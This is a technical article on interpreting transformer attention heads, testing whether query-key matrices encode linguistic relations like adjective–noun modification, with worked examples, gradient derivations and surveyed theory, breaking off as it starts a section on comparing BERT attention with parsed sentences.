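# Interpreting learned attention patterns: do query and key parameters implement linguistic relations?

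## How an attention head works, and what the adjective–noun example claims

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns a text into a row of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and refines them layer by layer until it can predict a missing or following word. Attention is the step that passes information from one word's vector to another's. Teachers often explain it with grammar. In "a fluffy blue creature", the model computes a query for adjectives from "creature" and matching keys from "fluffy" and "blue", and the vector for "creature" comes to represent something fluffy and blue. Nobody programs these queries and keys. Training adjusts the matrices that produce them only to improve prediction, so we have to measure whether any part of a model tracks a grammatical relation.

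Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a set of labelled links called dependency relations. Each link joins a dependent word to its governor, the word it depends on. An adjectival modifier ("amod" in annotated text) is an adjective linked to the noun it modifies. In the example, "fluffy" and "blue" are adjectival modifiers, and "creature" is the governor of both. Linguists often call the governor the "head", but this is unrelated to an attention head, which is a transformer component not designed to represent grammar.

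### From tokens to attention weights

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and the two open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) use one of 201,088. A lookup table gives each token its starting vector, so "blue" starts with the same vector in every sentence. The model then keeps a running vector for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. In the gpt-oss models it has 2,880 entries.

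An attention layer contains several attention heads working side by side. The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector of token $i$, leaving aside a rescaling step that most models apply first. A head multiplies it by a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix:

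$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The attention score of token $i$ for token $j$ is the dot product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a query:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would stall training. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

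$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum runs over every token that $i$ may see, so the weights from one token are all positive and add up to 1. When $\alpha_{ij}$ is large, token $i$ attends to token $j$: the token with the query does the attending. Finally the head averages the value vectors by these weights, and an output matrix carries the average back to the width of the residual stream, where the model adds it to $x_i$:

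$$h_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices act only in pairs. Substituting the definitions gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information it moves from there. The two are separate. A head could attend to adjectives without fail and carry away nothing of what they mean.

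Both products are large but of low rank. In gpt-oss the query-key matrix is 2,880 by 2,880, but each query has only 64 entries, so a head compares tokens along at most 64 directions of the residual stream. Unlike the textbook design, each gpt-oss layer has 64 query matrices but only 8 sets of keys and values, so eight heads share each set. Each head still has its own query-key matrix because it has its own query matrix.

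### One head by hand

In a simplified example using the phrase "a fluffy blue creature", the residual stream has five entries: article, adjective, noun, fluffiness and blueness. "A" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), "fluffy" is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), "blue" is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and "creature" is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The query matrix maps the noun entry to the query (4, 1) and every other entry to zero. The key matrix maps the adjective entry to (1, 0) and the article entry to (0, 1). The scores from "creature" follow, with $\sqrt{d_k} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$.

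| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.055 |
| fluffy | (1, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.459 |
| blue | (1, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.459 |
| creature | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.027 |

If the output-value matrix copies the fluffiness and blueness entries and drops the rest, the head adds (0, 0, 0, 0.459, 0.459) to "creature". The result is (0, 0, 1, 0.459, 0.459), which represents a noun with some fluffiness and some blueness. The query-key matrix in this example has only two nonzero entries, a 4 for a noun attending to an adjective and a 1 for a noun attending to an article, so the head's rule can be read directly from the matrix.

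The other tokens go through the same head. The query of "blue" is (0, 0), so all its scores are 0. If "blue" can attend only to itself and the words before it, "a", "fluffy" and "blue" each get a third of its attention weight. As an unintended result, "blue" takes on some of the meaning of "fluffy".

Heads in real models are far harder to interpret. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) gives the sizes for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Each token's vector has 12,288 entries, and each query or key has 128. A head has about 6.3 million parameters, and each of the 96 layers has 96 heads. None of the 12,288 entries is labeled "adjective" or anything similar.

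### Where the story comes from

Vaswani and colleagues already interpreted attention grammatically when they introduced the transformer. They wrote that many heads "appear to exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure" of sentences, and illustrated this with a few pictures from their translation model. The pictures come from the fifth of the six layers that read the source sentence. In one, several heads link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult". In another, two heads apparently resolve what "its" refers to, and in a third, the patterns of two heads resemble sentence structure. These are selected examples, with no count of how often the heads behave this way, and none shows a noun attending to its adjectives.

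That example owes its popularity to Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, and to his lesson of 7 April 2024, which Justin Sun adapted as text. Sanderson takes the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest" and imagines each noun asking: "Hey, are there any adjectives sitting in front of me?" Four days later the programmer Simon Willison, in a blog entry, called the lesson by far the clearest explanation of attention he had seen anywhere; Willison (2024) put the channel's following at over 6 million subscribers. (The text version at one point has "fluffy" attending to "creature". In the usual wording it is the other way round, since "creature" has the query.)

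Sanderson says that his example "is made up" and shows one thing the matrices could plausibly do. He adds that a head's true behaviour "is much harder to parse" because it results from tuning a huge number of parameters to reduce a loss. "Who knows" is his answer to what the imagined query matrix would do to words that are not nouns. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 13*, gives a similar warning about his own invented head, which matches nouns with articles. He expects that what real heads learn will probably be "weird and alien" and unrelated to grammar as people understand it. This is a stronger claim than Sanderson's, and without measurements it is also a guess.

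### Three rules that fit the same phrase

If a head in a real model attends from "creature" to "blue" and "fluffy", several rules could explain the pattern. The head may attend to the previous word, whatever it is, to any earlier adjective, or to the adjectives that modify this noun, which is the rule proposed in the adjective–noun example. Two more phrases help distinguish these rules.

| Phrase | From the noun | Previous word | Any earlier adjective | Adjectives that modify this noun |
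|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fluffy blue creature | creature | blue | fluffy, blue | fluffy, blue |
| the old man's blue hat | man | old | old | old |
| | hat | blue | old, blue | blue |
| the man was old and the creature slept | man | the | none | none |
| | creature | the | old | none |

In the creature phrase, the most heavily weighted word alone cannot distinguish the three rules, because "blue" satisfies all of them. The hat phrase reveals a head that attends to any adjective, but the previous word is also the true modifier for both nouns, so those two rules remain indistinguishable. Only the sentence about the sleeping creature distinguishes all three. Its adjective, "old", is a predicate linked to "man" by "was", so it modifies neither noun in the amod sense.

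The head worked by hand above follows the any-adjective rule, but also attends slightly to articles. From "hat", it gives "old" and "blue" a weight of 0.45 each, although "old" describes the man. From "creature" in the last phrase, it gives "old" a weight of 0.68.

Position makes matters worse, because it lets a head mix rules. The original transformer added a position signal to each token's starting vector. The most common method today, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. After the rotation the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are:

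$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} R^{\,j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $R$ rotates pairs of entries, the fastest pair by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that, so the head in effect has a slightly different query-key matrix for every distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that for any query and any chosen distance there is a key that makes the weight peak at that distance. To build a previous-word head, it is enough to give every token the same key and make the query a copy of that key turned by one step of a fast rotation. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, Barbero and colleagues found a head that attends to the previous token by position alone.

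A head can also favor adjectives that are close by. In Thomas's invented example, "the fat cat sat on the mat", the head gives a weight of 0.8 from "mat" to the nearer "the" and 0.1 to the farther one. He adds that he cannot think how a single head could select only the closest match, since it scores all tokens in parallel. A head cannot check whether a closer match exists, but a score that falls with distance has nearly the same effect, and position encodings make such a score easy to build. On "the old man's blue hat", a head of that kind would put most of the weight from "hat" on "blue", which would look like following the grammar. If "blue" were deleted, the head would attend from "hat" to "old", even though "old" describes the man.

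### When no adjective modifies the noun

In the sentence about the sleeping creature, a head that followed the modifier rule would have nothing to attend to from "man", because the only words available are "the" and "man". But softmax weights always add up to 1, so the hand-made head gives 0.67 to "the" and 0.33 to "man", and neither weight has any grammatical meaning.

Trained models mostly put the spare weight on one fixed position, usually the first token, which is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that one widely discussed explanation is that the weights must sum to one. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that heads attend to certain tokens by default when nothing matches. These tokens have small value vectors, so even a large weight on them adds very little to the head's output. The team therefore prefers to plot each weight multiplied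 by the length of its value vector.

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that some tasks force a softmax model to use the start marker as an attention sink. In his task, each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors, leaving out the first token, which is an empty start marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. If a non-trigger token kept a fixed share of its weight on ordinary tokens, the model could output zero only by having the value matrix shrink those tokens' vectors to almost nothing, which would leave nothing to average at the trigger. So any one-layer softmax model that solves the task must put nearly all its weight on the start marker at every non-trigger position. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink occurs in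 at least one layer at some position. Ran-Milo notes that the argument carries over almost unchanged to retrieving one particular earlier token, which is closer to what an adjective head would do. He also cites real cases, including a head in Gemma 7B that acts on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

The theorem depends on the normalisation. When Ran-Milo replaced the softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not require the weights to add up to a fixed sum, the sink disappeared and the model still solved the task. Some recent models also let a head withhold attention from every token. In gpt-oss, a learned extra term in the softmax denominator makes this possible. Another remedy is to multiply each head's output by a learned gate that can reduce it to near zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in a 15-billion-parameter model, the first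 token drew 46.7% of attention on average without the gate and 4.8% after training with it.

A heavy attention weight between two words is not by itself a sign of a relation between them. A test of the adjective–noun claim therefore needs nouns without adjectives as well as nouns with them.

### What a head can match, and in which direction

Apart from distance, the score depends only on the two vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. When a head compares "hat" with "old", it can therefore use only the information already in those two vectors, with no direct access to the rest of the sentence.

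"Old" modifies the man in "the old man's hat" but the hat in "the old wool hat". In the first layer, the vectors for "old" and "hat" come directly from the lookup table, and the two words are the same distance apart in both phrases if "man's" counts as one token. Every first-layer head therefore gives the pair the same score in both phrases, so none can follow the modifier rule here. (The weights may still differ a little, because "man's" and "wool" can get different scores, which changes the share left for the pair.) A later head can follow the rule only if earlier layers have computed which noun "old" modifies, or at least detected the possessive between "old" and "hat", and written that into the residual stream.

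Elhage and colleagues show how such a relay works in a small two-layer model. A first-layer head copies some information about the previous token into each token's vector. Second-layer heads, which they call induction heads, match the current token against those copies to find an earlier occurrence of it, and attend to the token that followed. They found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. An adjective head like the one in the example would depend on a similar relay, and finding one would not show where or how the model did the parsing.

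Reading direction limits where that parsing can take place. Models such as GPT-3 read left to right. Before the softmax, they set the score for every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Sanderson and Sun explain that training has the model predict the next token at every position of a passage at once, and later words would reveal the answer. In such a model, "creature" can attend to "fluffy", but not the reverse. In both hat phrases, the text up to and including "old" is "the old", so at every layer the vector for "old" and its key are the same in both phrases. Any difference in how strongly "hat" attends to "old" therefore has to come from the query of "hat", which can reflect the earlier word "man's" or "wool".

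BERT lets every token attend to both sides, so "old" can attend forward to its noun and record it, and a key as well as a query can carry the relation. To keep the training task from becoming trivial, Devlin and colleagues had the model recover a random 15% of tokens, most of them replaced by a placeholder. They describe BERT's architecture as nearly identical to that of OpenAI's first GPT, apart from the difference in attention masking. That difference matters a good deal for English adjectives, since most of them precede their nouns. A BERT head that attends from adjectives forward to nouns has no counterpart in a left-to-right model, where only the noun can attend to the adjective, except in phrases like "something blue", in which the adjective comes second.

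### Four claims in one sentence

"This head links nouns to their adjectives" can mean several things, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. The weights coincide with the relation. In ordinary text, the largest weight from a noun falls on an adjective that modifies it, and does so more often than under a positional baseline, a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance. Without that comparison a previous-word head would pass easily, because English adjectives so often stand right before their nouns.
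2. The weights still coincide with the relation when position and wording change: with more words between adjective and noun, with an unusual adjective, or with another noun's adjective nearby, as in "the old man's hat".
3. The parameters respond to the relation and not to a substitute. Parts of speech, distance and familiar pairs of words can each produce the right weights in a long list of test sentences, so this claim concerns what the query-key matrix picks out of the two vectors.
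4. The model uses the result. If the output-value matrix of the hand-made head were all zeros, its weights would look exactly as they do in the table, and "creature" would learn nothing about being fluffy. Testing this claim means changing the head or removing it, and seeing whether the model's predictions change.

The fourth claim can be true even if the third is false. A model may depend heavily on a head that only attends to the nearest earlier adjective, because in most English text that adjective is the one that modifies the noun.

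## Theory: what training rewards and what it leaves open

An attention head learns only from the model's errors in predicting words. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, and gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training therefore favors attending along a grammatical relation only if doing so improves prediction.

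### The gradient that reaches a score

Write $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$ for the averaged values at token $i$, before the output matrix acts on them, and $g_i = \partial L / \partial o_i$ for the gradient of the loss at that point. To lower the loss, $o_i$ should move in the direction $-g_i$. Since $o_i$ is a weighted sum, the effect of one weight is simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

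The softmax makes the tokens compete. Raising the score of token $j$ raises its own weight and lowers every other weight:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{im}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{im}(\delta_{mj} - \alpha_{ij})$$

Here $\delta_{mj}$ is 1 when $m = j$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two and summing over $m$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \sum_m (g_i \cdot v_m)\,\alpha_{im}(\delta_{mj} - \alpha_{ij}) = \alpha_{ij}\; g_i \cdot (v_j - o_i)$$

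Gradient descent subtracts this quantity, so a score rises when the token's value would lower the loss more than the current average does, and falls when the value would do worse. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same formula for a single attention layer. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) proves that this formula is identical to a policy gradient from reinforcement learning, which strengthens an action according to how much better than average it turned out.

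Suppose a head starts by giving each of the four tokens in "a fluffy blue creature" a weight of 0.25. The values have two entries, fluffiness and blueness, so "fluffy" has the value (1, 0), "blue" has (0, 1) and the other two tokens have (0, 0). The average is (0.25, 0.25). Suppose also that the next word is "purred", and that more fluffiness would make it more likely while blueness would have no effect, so $g = (-1, 0)$. The step raises the score of "fluffy" in proportion to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and lowers each of the other three scores in proportion to 0.0625. The score of "blue" therefore falls exactly as much as that of the article "a", even though "blue" modifies "creature" just as much as "fluffy" does.

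The push also depends on the factor $\alpha_{ij}$. If the head had given "fluffy" a weight of only 0.01, the push would have been about 19 times smaller, so a head gets little training signal about tokens to which it already gives little weight. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which each value vector becomes more useful to the tokens that attend to it most, and this raises their scores for it. An accidental preference early in training can therefore grow.

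The gradient passes from the scores to the matrices:

$$\nabla_{W_Q} L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}\, k_j x_i^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_{W_K} L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}\, q_i x_j^{\top}$$

When it helps for "creature" to attend to "fluffy", training moves the query of "creature" and the key of "fluffy" towards each other. Because all words share the same query and key matrices, other words' queries and keys move as well. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) describes these changes as updates to the query-key matrix. Each pair of tokens adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^{\top}$, the table of products of every entry in one token's vector with every entry in the other's.

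In the five-entry residual stream of the hand-made example, that table for "creature" and "fluffy" has two nonzero cells, noun–adjective and noun–fluffiness. The update adds equally to both. They diverge only over repeated updates, because every helpful adjective adds to the first cell and only "fluffy" adds to the second. If the vector of "fluffy" also encoded that a noun comes next, or that the word is rare, the update would add to the cells for those properties too.

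### Two rules, nearly the same reward

Most English adjectives stand directly before their noun, so a previous-word rule and the modifier rule usually pick the same token and get the same gradient. An invented example has 1,000 nouns with one adjective each. It assumes that bringing the right adjective to the noun lowers the loss by 0.2 and that bringing any other word leaves the loss unchanged.

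| Case | Nouns | Previous word | Nearest earlier adjective | True modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a blue hat | 950 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| a blue wool hat | 45 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| an expensive small business loan | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total reduction in loss | 1,000 | 190 | 199 | 200 |

The previous-word rule provides 95% of the benefit of the modifier rule, and the nearest-adjective rule provides 99.5%. The modifier rule's advantage over the previous-word rule is 0.01 per noun with an adjective, or about 0.0007 per token if such nouns occur once every 15 tokens.

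Even that advantage can disappear, because a previous-word head also operates at the other 14 tokens, where the preceding word is often informative. If it lowers the loss there by only 0.001 per token, it reduces the total loss by 0.204 for every 15 tokens, compared with 0.200 for a head that attends only from nouns to their modifiers.

A true modifier head is still possible, because small rewards add up over a long training run and a model has many heads. Once one head handles adjacent adjectives, the remaining error comes from phrases like "a blue wool hat", where another word separates the adjective from the noun, and another head can learn to reduce that error. The model as a whole would then handle the relation well, but neither head would match it alone.

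### Does the query-key matrix have a direction?

The adjectival modifier relation is one-way because the adjective depends on the noun. Saponati and colleagues argue that the training task influences whether a query-key matrix is one-way as well. A model like BERT, which reads in both directions, sometimes uses "creature" to predict "blue" and sometimes the reverse. The pair then adds two mirror-image tables of similar size, $x_i x_j^{\top}$ and $x_j x_i^{\top}$, to the matrix, which becomes more symmetric. In left-to-right training, the model predicts each word only from earlier ones. They predict that a few columns of the matrix then grow much larger than the rest, so that a few entries of the attended token's vector influence the scores much more than the others.

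Saponati and colleagues compared many trained models, including BERT, ModernBERT, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral. Models trained in both directions had more symmetric matrices, while left-to-right models had stronger columns. In a perfectly symmetric matrix, "creature" has the same score for "blue" as "blue" has for "creature". The attention weights can still differ, because softmax normalizes each token's scores separately. A head with a symmetric matrix could link adjectives with nouns, but its scores would not show which word governs the other.

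Symmetry is widespread among trained heads. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) measures how much of a query-key matrix's squared size lies in its symmetric part. The expected share for a random matrix of this kind is just above one half, and between 76% and 99% of trained heads exceed that level, depending on the model. The hand-made adjective head, whose rule runs only from nouns to other words, would score exactly one half. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) cites an experiment by Jamil and Kapadia on GPT-2 Large, a left-to-right model, in which the symmetric part mattered far more than the one-way part. The adjective example is usually described as a strictly one-way matching rule, and such a rule looks untypical of trained heads.

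### The same scores from different queries and keys

The usual story treats a query as a question that one could in principle read off the vector. But the loss depends on queries and keys only through their dot products, and many different pairs of matrices give the same ones. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix of size $d_k$ by $d_k$. Replace $W_Q$ by $A W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $A^{-\top} W_K$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $A$. Then

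$$(A W_Q x_i)^{\top} (A^{-\top} W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} A^{\top} A^{-\top} W_K x_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j$$

and every score is what it was before. The hand-made head shows how much the vectors can change. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Original head | After the change |
|---|---|---|
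| Query of "creature" | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Key of an adjective | (1, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Key of an article | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Query · adjective key | 4 | 4 |
| Query · article key | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of query and adjective key | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cosine of query and article key | 0.24 | 1.00 |

After the change, the head attends to adjectives exactly as before, but the query of "creature" is now identical to the key of an article. Anyone who compared the two by cosine, the usual measure of whether vectors point the same way, would wrongly conclude that the head attends from the noun to articles.

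The query-key matrix itself stays the same. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem about attention without rotary encoding. Suppose that all the matrices in two attention layers have full rank and that no two heads in a layer share a query-key matrix. If the two layers compute the same function, they can differ only in the order of their heads, in a change like the one above, and in a similar change between the value and output matrices. Almost all parameter settings meet these conditions.

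The softmax gives a second freedom, because adding a constant $c_i$ to all of token $i$'s scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. The constant multiplies every exponential by $e^{c_i}$, which cancels in the division. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) describes both freedoms for heads with biases, which are constant vectors that some models add to queries and keys. BERT adds a learned vector $b$ to every key. The extra term $q_i \cdot b$ is the same for all tokens that $i$ can attend to, so $b$ never changes an attention weight.

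The query is a "question" only in the sense that it compares tokens. In the hand-made head, the dot product of 4 between "creature" and an adjective has no meaning alone, since 104 for adjectives and 101 for articles would give the same relative weights as 4 and 1. The difference of 3 is meaningful because it gives an adjective about 8.3 times the weight of an article. One can still determine which properties of a token raise its score from "creature" from $W_{QK}$ and residual-stream vectors, but not from the query vector alone.

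Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw the general conclusion that angles and lengths of queries or keys describe one choice of parameters, not the function the model computes. In practice, the choice is not entirely arbitrary, because many training runs use weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Among all pairs of query and key matrices with the same product, those with the smallest total squared size differ only by rotations, which preserve angles. Angles between queries could therefore be meaningful, but only to the extent that training reached such a pair.

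The choice also affects further learning. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest case, which multiplies $W_Q$ by a number $c$ and divides $W_K$ by it. The scores stay the same, but the two gradients change in opposite ways, so the sizes of the heads' gradients and their ranking can change too. Ranking heads by gradient size to find the ones that matter for adjectives is therefore risky. Writing $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_{QK}$, a small step of plain gradient descent changes the query-key matrix by about

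$$\Delta W_{QK} \approx -\eta\,(G\, W_K^{\top} W_K + W_Q^{\top} W_Q\, G)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $c = 10$, the first term shrinks a hundredfold and the second grows a hundredfold. Two heads that behave identically today can thus learn different things from the same next sentence.

### What rotary encoding rules out

Rotary encoding places a rotation $R^{\,j-i}$ between query and key, so the matrix $A$ now has to cancel across that rotation at every distance. This requires $A^{\top} R = R A^{\top}$. Tran and colleagues show that, because $R$ rotates each pair of entries at its own speed, $A$ can only rotate each pair by a fixed angle and scale it. The change in the table above does neither, so in a rotary head it would alter the scores at every distance where the rotation has an effect.

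*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the freedom that remains in a rotary model. A head with $D$ entries per query has $D$ free numbers instead of $D^2$. Sharing keys reduces the total further, because heads that share a set of keys have to change together. In a layer with the dimensions of gpt-oss, where eight heads share each set of keys, these reductions together lower the count from 262,144 to 512. Yao and colleagues point out that the remaining freedom still changes angles, because each pair of entries can stretch by a different amount. So even in a rotary model, the cosine between a query and a key does not reliably show what the head matches.

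Rotary encoding also allows a useful split of the score. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, separates it into a part that ignores distance and a part that depends on it:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top}(R^{\,j-i} - I)\, W_K\, x_j$$

His measure $\rho$ is the squared size of the second matrix relative to the first, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on. The remaining freedom in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ does not affect it. If $\rho$ is zero, the scores cannot depend on any of those distances, so the head cannot be a previous-word head. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads, which match content wherever it appears, had low values of $\rho$. The rank correlation between $\rho$ and how strongly a head acted as an induction head ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. A high $\rho$ shows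 only that a head could use distance. Bento also warns that shifting all of a token's scores together can change $\rho$ without changing the attention weights.

### How heads come to differ

The architecture does not assign adjectives to one head and subjects to another. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies how a division of labour can arise in a model simple enough to solve. Each input is a sequence of vectors of random noise, one of which also contains a signal, a mixture of a few hidden directions whose proportions vary from input to input. The model has to output the vector containing the signal. Each head scores the vectors against its own learned vector, and the model takes an unweighted average of the heads' outputs.

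As the vectors become very long, training falls into two phases. If the signal has a nonzero average, all the heads first move together towards it, and none specialises. This takes a number of examples proportional to the vector length $D$. The heads separate only after about $D \log D$ examples, when they learn the other directions in decreasing order of how much the signal varies along them. In a simulation with $D = 10{,}000$, the heads began to learn the average at time 1 and to separate at about time 10.

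With ordinary softmax, the heads learn combinations of directions rather than one direction each. For two directions, one head may respond to their sum and another to their difference. Sagitova and colleagues found the same with images of handwritten digits, where each softmax head learned a blend of several digits. When the heads shared one normalisation, so that a head with low scores could contribute little or nothing on a given input, separate digits appeared in separate heads. If grammatical relations behaved like these directions, a head that mixed two relations would be a normal result of softmax training.

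Much depends on that "if". The model has a single layer and no output matrix, and its queries do not depend on the input, so it cannot represent a noun attending to its own adjective. The proof that the heads separate assumes a weak average signal and a small initialization, although simulations show the same behaviour beyond those limits. The argument for the order in which the later directions appear is partly heuristic.

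Capacity is another reason to spread relations over heads. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many links between particular items a layer can store. Given $m$ items and $m'$ one-way links among them, the layer sees any selection of the items and has to find, for each one, the linked items that are present. Adler proved that the total key dimension, which is the number of heads times the entries per key, must be at least of the order of

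$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream. The logic is that of storage: choosing $m'$ links out of $m^2$ possible ones takes a certain amount of information, and the query and key matrices have to hold it. Adler also constructed heads that come close to this bound for many kinds of link patterns.

Several small heads can do better than one large head even if every item has only one link. When there are far more items than dimensions, their vectors overlap, and each link stored in a head adds a little noise to the scores of the others. Dividing the links among heads leaves less noise in each. This works only if the heads' scores are not simply added together. Adler's main model counts only the highest score from any head, and he proved a similar result for softmax when each item has one target. The advantage persisted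 in experiments with a full one-layer transformer that used GPT-2's word vectors.

A "relation" here means a link between two particular items, such as "blue" and "sky", and the lower bound concerns the hardest patterns of links. A grammatical rule can need far less capacity. The hand-made head covers every noun and adjective with a single entry of the query, because its vectors already mark parts of speech. The capacity argument therefore gives a good reason to expect word-specific associations in many heads, but a weaker reason to expect them for the adjectival modifier relation in general. Adler's analysis also leaves out the value vectors and earlier layers, and handles position only by treating the same word at two positions as two items.

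### Nested brackets: one task, many attention patterns

Different attention patterns can also solve the same task equally well. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The last unmatched open bracket determines which type of bracket can close next. As with grammatically related words, it can be far away, with complete pairs in between. The obvious solution is a head that attends to that open bracket.

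Wen and colleagues proved that a model does not need such a head. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, a model of this kind that predicts perfectly at every length must meet a balance condition, under which the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel in the second layer. If they did not cancel, then as more complete pairs were inserted into a text, their sum would eventually outweigh the one open bracket that decides what can come next. Conversely, a suitable network can predict perfectly whenever the attention scores satisfy the condition.

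Even a head that attends equally to everything can satisfy it. In "( [ ]", let the value of "[" be some vector $b$ and the value of "]" be $-b$. The average over the three brackets then contains only the value of "(", the bracket still open. The feed-forward network, which processes each token separately after attention, can compute the answer from this average. The attention weights do not reflect the nesting. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, the model was more than 99% accurate.

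Ordinary training also produced a wide variety of patterns. The researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and nesting up to four deep. Every model predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. On one test sequence, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Most patterns did not look like the obvious solution. But when the researchers fixed the first layer to supply type and depth in a simple form, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variety depends heavily on how constrained the rest of the model is.

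A clear attention pattern can also be misleading. A one-layer model trained to copy its input reached over 90% accuracy while its head attended to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The model could copy because the residual stream already carried each token to the output. Inspecting a single weight matrix can mislead too. Wen and colleagues proved that one can prune the same large random transformer into two models that compute different functions but agree on any one chosen weight matrix.

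The same could happen in English, since language models also have value vectors and feed-forward networks that can do work the attention pattern does not show, but we can't infer from the bracket results how often it does. Two matched brackets can cancel because they no longer matter to what comes next, whereas "fluffy" and "creature" both continue to matter. With uniform attention, "hat" in "the old man's blue hat" would receive "old" and "blue" in equal amounts, and later layers would have to sort out which belongs to the hat. A head that attends to "blue" would make that step unnecessary. The proof that balance is enough also uses a six-layer feed-forward network, much deeper than the usual two layers, and the trained models had only one head per layer. Wen and colleagues note that other researchers have found heads with readable patterns in language models, and that their own results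 do not exclude such heads. For adjectives, the bracket results mainly limit negative conclusions, because a model may keep track of which adjective belongs to which noun even if no head attends from nouns to their modifiers.

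## Attention weights compared with parsed sentences

The most direct test of the adjective–noun claim compares a head's attention weights with grammatical annotations of the same sentences. It addresses the first of the four claims, that the weights coincide with the relation more often than a positional baseline does. Researchers did most of this work in 2018 and 2019 on BERT and translation models, and it is still the main evidence for heads that track grammatical relations.

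### From weights to a score

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) set out the method that most later studies follow. The study used BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a treebank (a collection of parsed sentences) from the Wall Street Journal.
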